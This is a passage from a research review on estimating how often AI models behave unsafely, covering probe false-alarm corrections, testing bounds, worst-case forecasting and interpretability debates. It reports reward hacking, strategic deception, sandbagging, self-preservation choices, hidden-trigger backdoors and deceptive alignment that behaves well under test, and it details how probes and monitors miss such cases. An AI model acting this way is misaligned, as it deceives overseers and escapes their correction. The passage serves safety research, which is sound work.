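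A strong correlation between models' self-reports and their harmful conduct can fail to hold even among models fine-tuned from the same base. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared how harmful 15 model variants were with how misaligned they rated themselves, and found a rank correlation of 0.79. The variants included unmodified base models, which scored near zero on both measures, so part of the correlation again comes from comparing two kinds of model. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. The models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice behaved harmfully and chose a description of a misaligned AI as the better match for themselves in at least 96% of trials. The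 models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the description of an aligned AI, yet over ten attempts per question they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively.

A self-report is not an internal signal in the sense used here, but an internal signal would have the same problem. Someone who fitted the relation on the three advice models would have predicted that the security model was safe, when it was one of the most harmful. Besides sharing a base model, the comparison models need to have become unsafe in the same way that the model in question might.

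### Counting flags in one model's traffic

A company that already runs a model can run a detector, such as a probe, on its own traffic instead of comparing the model with others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports probes that outperformed language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, so a company could afford to score every conversation.

The share of conversations that a detector flags is not the misbehaviour rate, though. Let f be the share flagged. The sensitivity s is the chance that the detector flags a real case, and the specificity c is the chance that it passes a clean one. Flags come from real cases and from false alarms:

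f = s · A + (1 − c) · (1 − A)

Solving for the average rate A gives

A = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges.

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 0.12% of conversations. The corrected rate is 0.0002 / 0.799, or about 0.025%. A million conversations would produce 1,200 flags, of which about 1,000 are false alarms and 200 are real, and the detector would miss another 50 real cases. The result is extremely sensitive to the assumed specificity:

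| Assumed specificity | False alarms per million conversations | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.150% |
| 99.95% | about 500 | 0.088% |
| 99.90% | about 1,000 | 0.025% |
| 99.88% | about 1,200 | 0 |
| 99.85% | about 1,500 | −0.038% |

Lowering the specificity by 0.02 percentage points reduces the estimate from 0.025% to zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative, and therefore meaningless, whenever the flag rate is below the false-positive rate.

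More traffic doesn't solve this problem. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), which addresses the same problem in antibody surveys, splits the variance of the corrected rate into three parts, one from the survey itself and two from the samples used to measure sensitivity and specificity. A company with unlimited traffic can make the survey part negligible, but not the other two. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, it would need about 384,000 conversations known to be clean. Even then, the corrected rate would be uncertain by half its value. Anyone able to check that many conversations by hand would do better to check a random sample of live traffic instead of using the detector.

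A probe's error rates can also change after they are measured. In one agent benchmark in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that when developers update a model, the false-positive rate at a fixed probe threshold can change while the AUROC hardly does. Checking only how well the probe ranks cases therefore misses most of the failures. The paper uses a twofold change as its cutoff for failure, which is reasonable for an alarm but far too loose for estimating how often unsafe conduct occurs. In the example above, doubling the false-positive rate would make the estimate negative.

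Some probes have much lower specificity than 99.9%. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes set to catch 90% of an agent's tool-calling errors also flagged about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. With a false positive rate of 34%, distinguishing a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases from one that never occurs would take about 275 million cases, even if both of the probe's error rates were known exactly.

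Reviewers can get around the specificity problem by checking a random sample of flagged conversations. If a share v of the flags are correct, then A = f · v / s, which does not require knowing the specificity. In the example, v is one sixth, so A is 0.0012 × (1/6) / 0.8, or 0.025% as before. Checking a few hundred flagged conversations would estimate v reasonably well.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because nobody sees the cases that the detector misses. Confirmed flags give a lower bound on the rate, here 0.02%, but no upper bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognized only about a fifth of the defect patterns in a company's transaction agents. The judge reported no defects at all in one dataset, and the paper argues that a zero from such a judge cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels. Sensitivity measured on one model also may not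 carry over to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that an AI judge's error rates can be reused only if they stay the same across models. This assumption is riskier for a probe, because its input is the activations of the model that has changed.

The correction works much better for common behaviours. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution, instead of doing the task as intended. The company tested three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. It computed a direction from simple synthetic code examples, and the internet texts that activate this direction most strongly include passages about cheating and gaming speed tests. Probes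 built on this finding caught cases that a language model reading the agents' written reasoning had missed.

Misjudging how often a probe raises false alarms hardly matters when the true rate of unsafe conduct is high, but it matters much more when the rate is low. Suppose a probe has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, but its users believe the specificity is 99.9%. If the true rate is 50%, they will estimate 50.6%. Some measured rates are far lower. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. If the true rate is 0.8%, the probe's users will estimate 1.9%, more than twice the true rate.

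The low figures don't show that Goodfire's are wrong, because the models and tasks differ. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking also include reasoning about hidden tests, which another judge might not count as cheating. An average rate for "reward hacking" depends on how the term is defined as much as on the detector.

### Plain testing as the yardstick

Suppose someone draws n inputs at random from the context distribution, runs the model once on each and sees no failures. A model with average rate A would produce this result with probability (1 − A)^n. That probability falls to 5% when A is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The uneven and flat models in the worked example have an average rate of 1.6 in 10,000, and setting the bound at that rate requires about 19,000 runs without a failure.

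A model whose true rate is exactly 1.6 in 10,000 would pass that test one time in 20, as intended. A model ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. If one failure turns up in n runs, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 30,000 runs in all to establish the original bound. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than bounding it, takes nearly 100 observed failures, or about 600,000 runs. If the tester relies on a detector that catches only a fraction s of failures, zero flags in n runs give a bound of 3/(s · n). At a sensitivity of 20%, the test needs about 94,000 runs instead of 19,000.

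Plain testing needs very few runs for common behaviours, and in Messenger's data one harmful request would have predicted a model's compliance rate better than the whole scan. If the answer to one randomly chosen request is scored 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, the share of the variance between models that it explains is Var(A) / [Ā · (1 − Ā)], where Ā is the average of the models' rates. This is about 0.10 / 0.22, or 45%, compared with 30% for the gap. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model, while all 20 requests took two to three minutes. Messenger argues for scanning because developers can train a model to refuse well-known test requests, and for such a model the scan could add information that the requests miss.

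A signal has more to offer when failures are rare, because then almost every run is clean in safe and unsafe models alike. It can serve as a prior, meaning a starting estimate that test runs then update. Suppose a new model is either a bad one, which fails at 1.6 in 10,000, or a good one, which practically never fails, and that the two are equally likely at the start. Suppose also that a reassuring signal is L times as common among good models as among bad ones. After a reassuring signal and n clean runs, the odds that the model is bad are e^(−0.00016 · n) / L. Bringing the probability of a bad model down to 5% takes

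n = ln(19 / L) / 0.00016

For an uninformative signal (L = 1), the formula gives 18,400 runs, close to the number the 3/n rule gives. The number falls to 9,700 at L = 4, to 4,700 at L = 9, and to zero at L = 19, where the signal alone would be enough.

In Messenger's data, all six models with compliance below 60% had gaps above the pass mark of 3.5, and so did two of the eight models with compliance of 75% or more, which gives L = 4. But two out of eight is compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 65%, so L could be from 1.5 to 31, and the number of runs still needed could be from 15,700 down to none. Messenger also set the pass mark using these same models, and their compliance rates differ by tens of percentage points, so these data don't show that the gap can detect a difference of 1 in 10,000.

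The toxic-persona feature is a better candidate for a prior on rare failures because it rose at 5% bad training data, while misalignment showed up in the test answers only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues interpret the early rise as a possible warning. The models with 5% bad data may have been misaligned too rarely for the test to detect, or not at all, in which case the rise was a false alarm. Many more runs on those models would distinguish the two.

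### One average for several behaviours

So far, A has been the rate of one specified behaviour. Developers would like a single number for a model's conduct in general, which is reasonable only if behaviours rise and fall together. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as deception, flattery and resistance to shutdown. An AI judge scored each response from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary). A general factor, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, explained 60.2% of the variance, and the next factor explained 7.8%.

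A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the general factor. Strategic deception has a loading of 0.963, so a signal that tracked the general factor perfectly would explain 93% of the differences between models in strategic deception. The same signal would explain only 5% of the differences in sandbagging (hiding one's abilities), which has a loading of 0.232, and about 1% in self-preservation, the only behaviour with a negative loading (−0.113).

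Petrova and Burden suggest that self-preservation may be unrelated or even opposed to general alignment. "Unrelated" is the safer reading, because with 24 models a correlation of −0.113 has a 95% interval from about −0.49 to 0.30. They also write that models high on the general factor show less self-preserving behaviour, but if a score of 5 is exemplary for self-preservation too, a negative loading suggests they show more. Either way, a good general score is no evidence about self-preservation.

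The factor calls for some caution because there are fewer models than behaviours. It also correlates at 0.72 with an index of general capability, so a signal that only tracked capability would seem to predict alignment. The scores are grades on deliberately difficult scenarios, so they do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary traffic.

Experiments on a single model's internals also suggest that one number can't summarise its unsafe conduct. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic-persona direction to GPT-4o's activations, the model recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors. A different feature, for sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors. Adding up the rates doesn't solve the problem, because the total mostly reflects the common behaviours. If a model flatters users in 1% of conversations and sabotages work in 1 in 100,000, the combined rate is about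 1% with or without the sabotage. Predicting sabotage therefore requires measuring its rate separately and testing a signal against that rate.

### How much evidence is enough

A few dozen randomly chosen requests are enough to answer a coarse question, such as whether someone has removed a model's refusals, provided the model hasn't been trained on those requests. To put an upper limit near 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, about 19,000 runs in which the judge finds no failure are enough by themselves, if the inputs come from the traffic the model will face and the judge catches nearly every failure. A count of a detector's flags can replace those runs if reviewers read a sample of the flags and someone has measured the detector's sensitivity on naturally occurring failures of the same model.

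The standard for a signal fitted to other models follows from the 3/n rule, with n counting bad models instead of runs. A signal justifies L = 4, which would halve the testing, if at most a quarter of bad models look reassuring. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers need 11 bad models, and the signal must expose every one. To justify L = 19 and skip the testing, they need 56, again with none missed. Both figures assume that good models always look reassuring. The bad models must also belong to the same comparison class as the new one, and researchers must fix the threshold before seeing them. Messenger had eight models with high compliance, and two of them looked reassuring on the signal.

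## Predicting the worst case

The worst case W(S) is defined over a stated set of inputs S, which can be enormous. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. Nobody can test them all, and nearly all of them are gibberish that no user would type. Researchers therefore narrow the question, and "worst case" has come to mean three different quantities.

The **worst possible input** is W(S) when S contains every input someone could send. It matters when attackers can search for a weakness and reuse what they find.

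The **worst of n sampled inputs** is the highest p(x) among n inputs drawn at random from a context distribution. It matters when a developer wants to know whether any ordinary user will happen to send an input that the model handles badly nearly every time.

The **chance of at least one failure in n uses** is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ))

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. If inputs arrive at random, it depends only on the average rate A, as in the worked example. Predicting it therefore requires the same evidence as predicting A, except that when n is large, A may have to be tiny to keep the risk low.

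For the two invented models, the three quantities look like this:

| Quantity | Uneven model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible input | 50% | 0.016% |
| Worst of 1,000 sampled inputs | 1% in about nine samples out of ten, otherwise 50% | 0.016% |
| Worst of 100,000 sampled inputs | 50%, almost certainly | 0.016% |
| At least one failure in 1,000 uses | 15% | 15% |

### Why a high correlation is weak evidence here

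Trigger inputs make up 0.01% of the uneven model's traffic. Suppose a signal equals log p(x) exactly on chat and coding inputs but gives trigger inputs the same score as ordinary chat. Its correlation with log p(x) across all traffic is still 0.99. An alarm for risky inputs that misses every trigger input still classifies 99.99% of inputs correctly.

Comparing the signal with actual failures would show that it doesn't rank trigger inputs at the top, because the trigger causes 50 of the 160 failures per million inputs. The signal's AUC for separating failures from clean runs would be 0.81, against 0.97 for a signal that also put the trigger at the top. But testers would need about a million runs to collect those 160 failures, and by then the 50 or so caused by the trigger would have revealed it without any signal. If researchers instead build a test set from failures they already know about,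 the set contains no trigger inputs, so missing the trigger can't lower the measured AUC.

### Extrapolating from the highest test scores

Jones and colleagues try to predict the worst of n sampled inputs from a much smaller test. Their method has four steps.

Jones and colleagues first estimated p(x) for each of m test queries. In the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so the researchers mostly used the probability that the model gives one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. This proxy ignores other wordings of the same information.

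Next, they convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from −2.2 at p = 0.0001 to −1.9 at 0.001 and 0.4 at 0.5. It has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability.

Then they take the ten highest scores. For each one they note the share of queries that score above it, written S(ψ), and they fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = a·ψ + b

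Finally, they extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability, p. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the top 1% of queries reach p = 0.0001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a reduction of a quarter, and the forecast repeats that reduction:

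| Number of queries n | −ln p | p exceeded by one query in n | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.0056 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.021 | forecast |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have a misbehaviour probability of about 2%. An attacker who finds that query and sends it 50 times can expect one success.

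The same line gives a third risk measure, the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. In this example, the line implies that p(x) exceeds 10% for about one query in 6.6 million.

Small errors in the measured points change the forecast a lot. If the top 0.1% really reached 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.6%, and if they reached 0.002, it would be 5.9%. The choice of scale also matters. Extending a straight line in ln p, so that p keeps growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries, would give a forecast of 10%.

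Jones and colleagues justify their scale with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For a broad class of distributions, the highest of many draws follows one of three standard forms. If it follows the Gumbel form, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores lead to the Gumbel form. Jones and colleagues suggest that they do, by analogy with the regular way that models improve during training, and then check this against data.

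Forecasts of the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, made from 100 to 1,000 test queries, came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and a target of 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. However, many of the true values were extremely small, some near 10^−40, and an error of that size matters little for them.

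Underestimating the worst case is more dangerous than overestimating it. The straight-line method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. The baseline relies mostly on ordinary queries, so this is direct evidence that a model's typical conduct is a poor guide to its extremes.

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that offered it more power, protection from shutdown or a chance to copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues forecast the probability of the bad choice under the worst of up to 90,000 system prompts, and report an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no test prompt has raised that probability above one half, but there the advantage over the baseline was much smaller,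 with errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

The forecasts start from output probabilities, so they don't require access to activations. A probe could reduce the computation needed by selecting which queries to sample repeatedly. But if it ranked a dangerous query too low, that query would drop out of the top ten and the forecast would be too low.

### When deployment contains something the test did not

All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they don't, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The forecasts can fail badly even when this assumption holds.

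In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They based the risk score on the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 for Qwen3-0.6B. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the target set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

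Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts:

forecast − truth ≈ noise + curvature − missing kind

The noise comes from which queries happen to land in a small test set. Its distribution is the same for every model apart from scale, and with ten scores it tends to push the forecast up. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues, who found that their forecasts were too high more often than too low. The curvature term appears when the highest scores don't lie on a straight line, and it can push the forecast either way. The last term appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test set lacks, and it can only make the forecast too low.

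The last term can be large, as it is for the uneven model. A test of 1,000 inputs will usually contain no trigger. If its ten highest scores all come from coding, they all equal the score for p = 0.01, and the forecast stays at 1% regardless of how many inputs the model receives in deployment. The true worst case among 100,000 inputs is 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecaster that observes only common inputs can fix this if the model's scores on them carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

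They propose changing the model instead, by fine-tuning it until the forecast becomes accurate. They tested this in a game where Qwen3-0.6B must keep a password secret and about 0.3% of prompts are optimized attacks. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. A gentler version that barely changed the model reduced it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. Without a safeguard, training improved the forecast by making the model riskier, and the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They therefore let training lower risk scores but not raise them. The method also needs training sets large enough to contain the rare kind of input, so it offers little protection against a trigger nobody has thought of.

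### Estimating rare failures from altered inputs, activations and models

Forecasting works from inputs that testers happened to sample. Other methods deliberately make failures more common and then correct the estimate. The standard one is importance sampling. Suppose testers know the uneven model's trigger. They can raise its share of the test inputs from 0.01% to 10% and count each failure on it as a thousandth of a failure. In 1,000 runs they would see about 50 trigger failures with a total weight of 0.05, which gives the correct rate of 50 per million. This takes far fewer runs than ordinary sampling, but only because the testers already know the trigger.

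Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this kind of search with a method based on activations. The task, which they call low probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model produces a specified output on a given distribution of inputs when the output is too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters. The models always chose the most probable token, so each input either led to the specified token or didn't, and the methods had to estimate the share of inputs that did. The true shares lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion samples per distribution, then limited each method to 65,536 model calls.

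The search methods look for inputs that produce the token and weight them by how likely they were in the original distribution. The activation method, quadratic logit decomposition, makes its estimate without finding such an input. It records the activation just before the output layer for each sampled input and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines each first part with every second part, as though the parts were independent. This turns n real activations into n² combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token.

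Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which is a search method, was more accurate at every model size. The search methods also needed access to the model's weights, because they used gradients to estimate how swapping a token in the input would change the score of the target token. The comparison was therefore not between testing a model from outside and looking inside it.

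Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ranked the methods differently on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, but they fitted the adjustment using the true probabilities, which a developer facing a real rare failure wouldn't have.

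Parulekar and Liu score the unadjusted estimates and add a new activation method. The new method starts with many simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. If eight rounds each kept a tenth of the activations, the estimated probability would be 0.1^8, or one in 100 million. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older activation method on the two-layer one. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, the older method did better because its estimates tend to be too high.

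Using a model's internals can work better than search when the target is so rare that search finds no examples. This result covers only tiny models and single tokens. The new method also depends on a fitted distribution of activations, and it produced some severe underestimates where the tails of that distribution were wrong.

Angell and colleagues work with models of up to 14 billion parameters and full answers, but they estimate p(x) for one input at a time. They build an unsafe variant of the model by adding a direction to its activations, such as one that suppresses refusal. They sample answers from the variant and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. An answer with a probability of one in a million under the original and one in a hundred under the variant counts as 0.0001 of a harmful answer. If the variant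 differs too much from the original, the weights become extreme and the estimate unreliable. To limit this, they tune the strength of the added direction, blend the two models' token probabilities and have the original model finish some of the answers.

Estimates based on the model's internals matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Someone still has to supply each input x, so the method does not replace the search for bad inputs.

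Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case on unseen inputs. They estimated p(x) for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings described earlier and accurately predicted how likely the rest were to include one with p(x) above a given threshold. Because each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, nearly every request presumably had rewordings in both groups. The result is therefore better evidence that the method works on new rewordings of the same requests than that it works on new subjects.

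The largest reported reduction in rollouts, or sampled runs of the model, comes from Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of an abliterated copy, which complies with most harmful requests. As the original model's share of the blend rises, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. They measure the rate where compliance is still common and extend the line to the original model alone. For example, if compliance were 10% at a share of 0.7 and 1% at 0.8, the line would predict 0.01% for the original model.

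Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of these requests Qwen would grant at least once in 100,000 attempts. The blended models matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and they did better than importance sampling. But the importance sampling here drew answers straight from the abliterated model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use, so a tuned version might have come closer. The test also measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their rates. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed regularity and may fail elsewhere.

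Like the method of Angell and colleagues, this one needs a variant of the model in which the failure is common. Researchers can make such a variant for harmful requests because they know how to suppress refusal, but nobody has a comparable technique for sabotage that depends on an unknown trigger.

### Finding a failure and excluding one

As with red teaming, a single bad input is enough to show that the worst case is bad. If a model fails in 10 of 20 runs on some input, p(x) lies between 27% and 73% with 95% confidence, so W(S) is at least 27%. The 20 runs should be separate from the search that found the input, because a search favors inputs on which the model happened to fail.

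No number of clean random tests shows that the worst case is good. If testers draw n random inputs and none is bad, the 3/n rule limits how common bad inputs are, but not how badly the model behaves on them. Testers need about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of meeting the uneven model's trigger at least once. Because the model fails on only half of trigger inputs, they need about 60,000 for the same chance of seeing a failure.

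An internal signal can help with that last difference. If it reacts to a trigger input even when the model behaves safely, 30,000 inputs are enough. This reduces the number of inputs needed by a factor of 1/p(x), which would be 100 for a trigger with a failure probability of 1%. The testers still have to sample an input that contains the trigger.

The absence of a warning signal in a model's internals is evidence against a bad worst case only to the extent that a bad worst case would have set off the signal. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden trigger, and the signal never gives a false alarm. If the signal detects 95% of such triggers, seeing no signal lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it detects half, seeing no signal lowers the chance only to 5.3%. The lower probability does not make a model that has the trigger any less dangerous. Researchers can measure the detection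 rate only on triggers they know about, usually ones they planted themselves.

### Assurance without finding a bad input

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) presents the main case for using internals to rule out failures. It argues that searching for bad inputs and training the model on them can't remove failures that are too rare for the search to find. This method can also fail against deceptive alignment, in which a model pursuing harmful goals behaves well whenever it detects a possible test. The essay therefore proposes estimating the probability of catastrophe over a broad distribution of inputs without having to find an input that causes one.

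Researchers estimate the probability of a catastrophic action by tracking a whole distribution of inputs through the network instead of individual inputs. They approximate the distribution of activations this produces in the first layer, then continue layer by layer to the output. From the output distribution, they calculate the probability of an action that a second network, trained to recognize catastrophic actions, would classify as catastrophic. The simplest version describes each layer's activations by a multidimensional bell curve.

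In the essay's example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 features of the model are active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophic action is 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. This estimate depends heavily on independence. If all 20 features always became active together, for instance because the model had formed a harmful plan, the probability would be one in 100.

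The Alignment Research Center replies to part of this worry by arguing that even a crude estimate could distinguish a benign model from a deceptive one. A catastrophic action requires many coordinated steps, so a benign model would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model would sometimes take one on purpose after mistaking a test for real use, which would make its probability far higher. This is plausible, but only if the estimator detects the link between the features, which is the hard part.

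Alignment Research Center researchers also argue from a theoretical case, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled code designed to be irreversible, so searching for an input that produces one particular code is computationally infeasible. Yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate, because the hash behaves like a random number. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example more relevant to safety, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers would catch this only if they thought to write 2032 into a prompt.

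So far the evidence for the programme is thin. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling, and that it didn't know how to build a sufficiently reliable detector of catastrophes. Parulekar and Liu have since made some progress. They also describe 2026 work by Wu and colleagues that estimates rare events in wide random networks more accurately than sampling does, without running any inputs. But those networks are untrained, so they contain nothing like a learned trigger.

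Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers can now find jailbreaks only by trial, and that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disputes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability offers a realistic route to such high reliability. He used to hold the view he criticizes.

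He accepts that a deceptive model could fake its outputs more easily than its internal processing. But he objects that people are sceptical of outputs and not of interpretability, whose tools also make errors. Models also store many features in overlapping directions, which makes the features hard to separate. Showing that a model contains no mechanism for deception means proving a negative, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

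One commenter replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. Another answered that explanations so far account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. A third doubted that the understood part would be free of hidden deception, because a reconstruction can carry information that its labels don't describe. The proposal is sound in principle, but at those percentages it would leave out most of the model.

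A stronger reply today is that companies train their models' outputs heavily to seem friendly, so a deployed model's words may be less informative than those of the experimental models on which questioning works well. This training may have put less pressure on the model's internals. Internal signals are therefore worth using alongside other tests, as Nanda also recommends, since their errors may differ from those of behavioural tests. However, the absence of a warning signal does not prove that a model is safe. By December 2025, Nanda's team was moving away from complete reverse-engineering and toward methods that researchers can check on current models (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

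The Alignment Research Center needs only a good estimate of one probability, not complete understanding, so Nanda's argument doesn't refute its programme. But the programme faces a version of the same problem, because a low estimate could mean that the model is safe or that the estimator missed a dependence between features.

### Sufficient evidence for each version

The average failure rate must be below one in 10 million to keep the chance of any failure in 100,000 random uses below 1%. Showing this by the 3/n rule takes about 30 million runs without a failure. Methods that are 10 to 30 times more efficient on single inputs would help here only if someone showed the same gain across a whole distribution.

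A forecast for the worst of n sampled inputs deserves some trust if the test inputs come from real traffic and the method has passed a trial on the same model. A developer with 100,000 scored inputs can fit the line to 1,000 of them, predict the worst of the rest and compare the prediction with the actual worst. Even after a successful trial, the test may miss some kinds of input. A test of m inputs has a 95% chance of including any given kind that makes up 3/m of traffic, while deployment will probably include any kind that makes up more than 1/n. With m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the test may miss any kind with a share between 0.001% and 0.3%, even though that kind is likely to appear in deployment. The uneven model's trigger, at 0.01%, is in that range. Random testing closes this gap only when m is at least 3n, and a developer who could test that many inputs would not need a forecast.

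Twenty new runs on one bad input can establish that a model is unsafe in the worst case, but no existing signal can establish that it is safe. A signal would come closer if one team planted triggers in many models, another team searched for them and failed, and the signal still detected them. If it detected all of about 60 planted triggers, the 3/n rule would show that it misses fewer than 5% of triggers of that type. Researchers would still need a reason to think that triggers that arose by accident in training, or that a model had learned to conceal, are of the same type.

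## Predicting conduct in particular contexts

Models commonly behave well in one context and badly in another, and a hidden trigger is an extreme case of this. Many users care about only one or two contexts, so the useful prediction for them is a **profile**, which lists the context rate C(k) for each context k. The uneven model's profile is 0.001% in chat, 1% in coding and 50% on trigger inputs, while the flat model's is 0.016% in all three.

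Each context rate is the average rate plus a deviation:

C(k) = A + d(k)

Weighted by traffic, the deviations add up to zero. Predicting the profile takes a signal that differs between contexts and follows d(k).

The idea of a profile comes from personality psychology, where researchers had long treated a person's variation between situations as noise and averaged it out. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued that much of this variation follows a stable pattern of the form "if A, she does X, but if B, she does Y". Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. One child was unusually aggressive in speech when an adult gave a warning, and another when a peer approached in a friendly way. The researchers subtracted what was typical in each situation, then compared each child's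 profile across two separate sets of occasions. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk, so the profiles were only partly stable. A model with fixed weights and settings has an exactly stable profile, but that profile is difficult to measure or predict.

### How training makes conduct depend on context

Suppose some of a model's training examples show harmful conduct, and these share a feature, such as a code format, that the harmless examples lack. A model that always behaved badly would fit only the harmful examples, while one that behaved badly only when the feature was present would fit all the examples. Adding more harmless examples without the feature penalizes general bad behaviour but not bad behaviour that depends on the feature.

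Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this pattern after three fixes for emergent misalignment. The first fix dilutes the bad data with harmless data, and the second adds harmless training afterwards. The third changes the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. The standard test asks eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and samples 100 answers to each. The researchers then repeated the questions with cues that resembled the bad training data:

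| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Cue added | Misaligned answers with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
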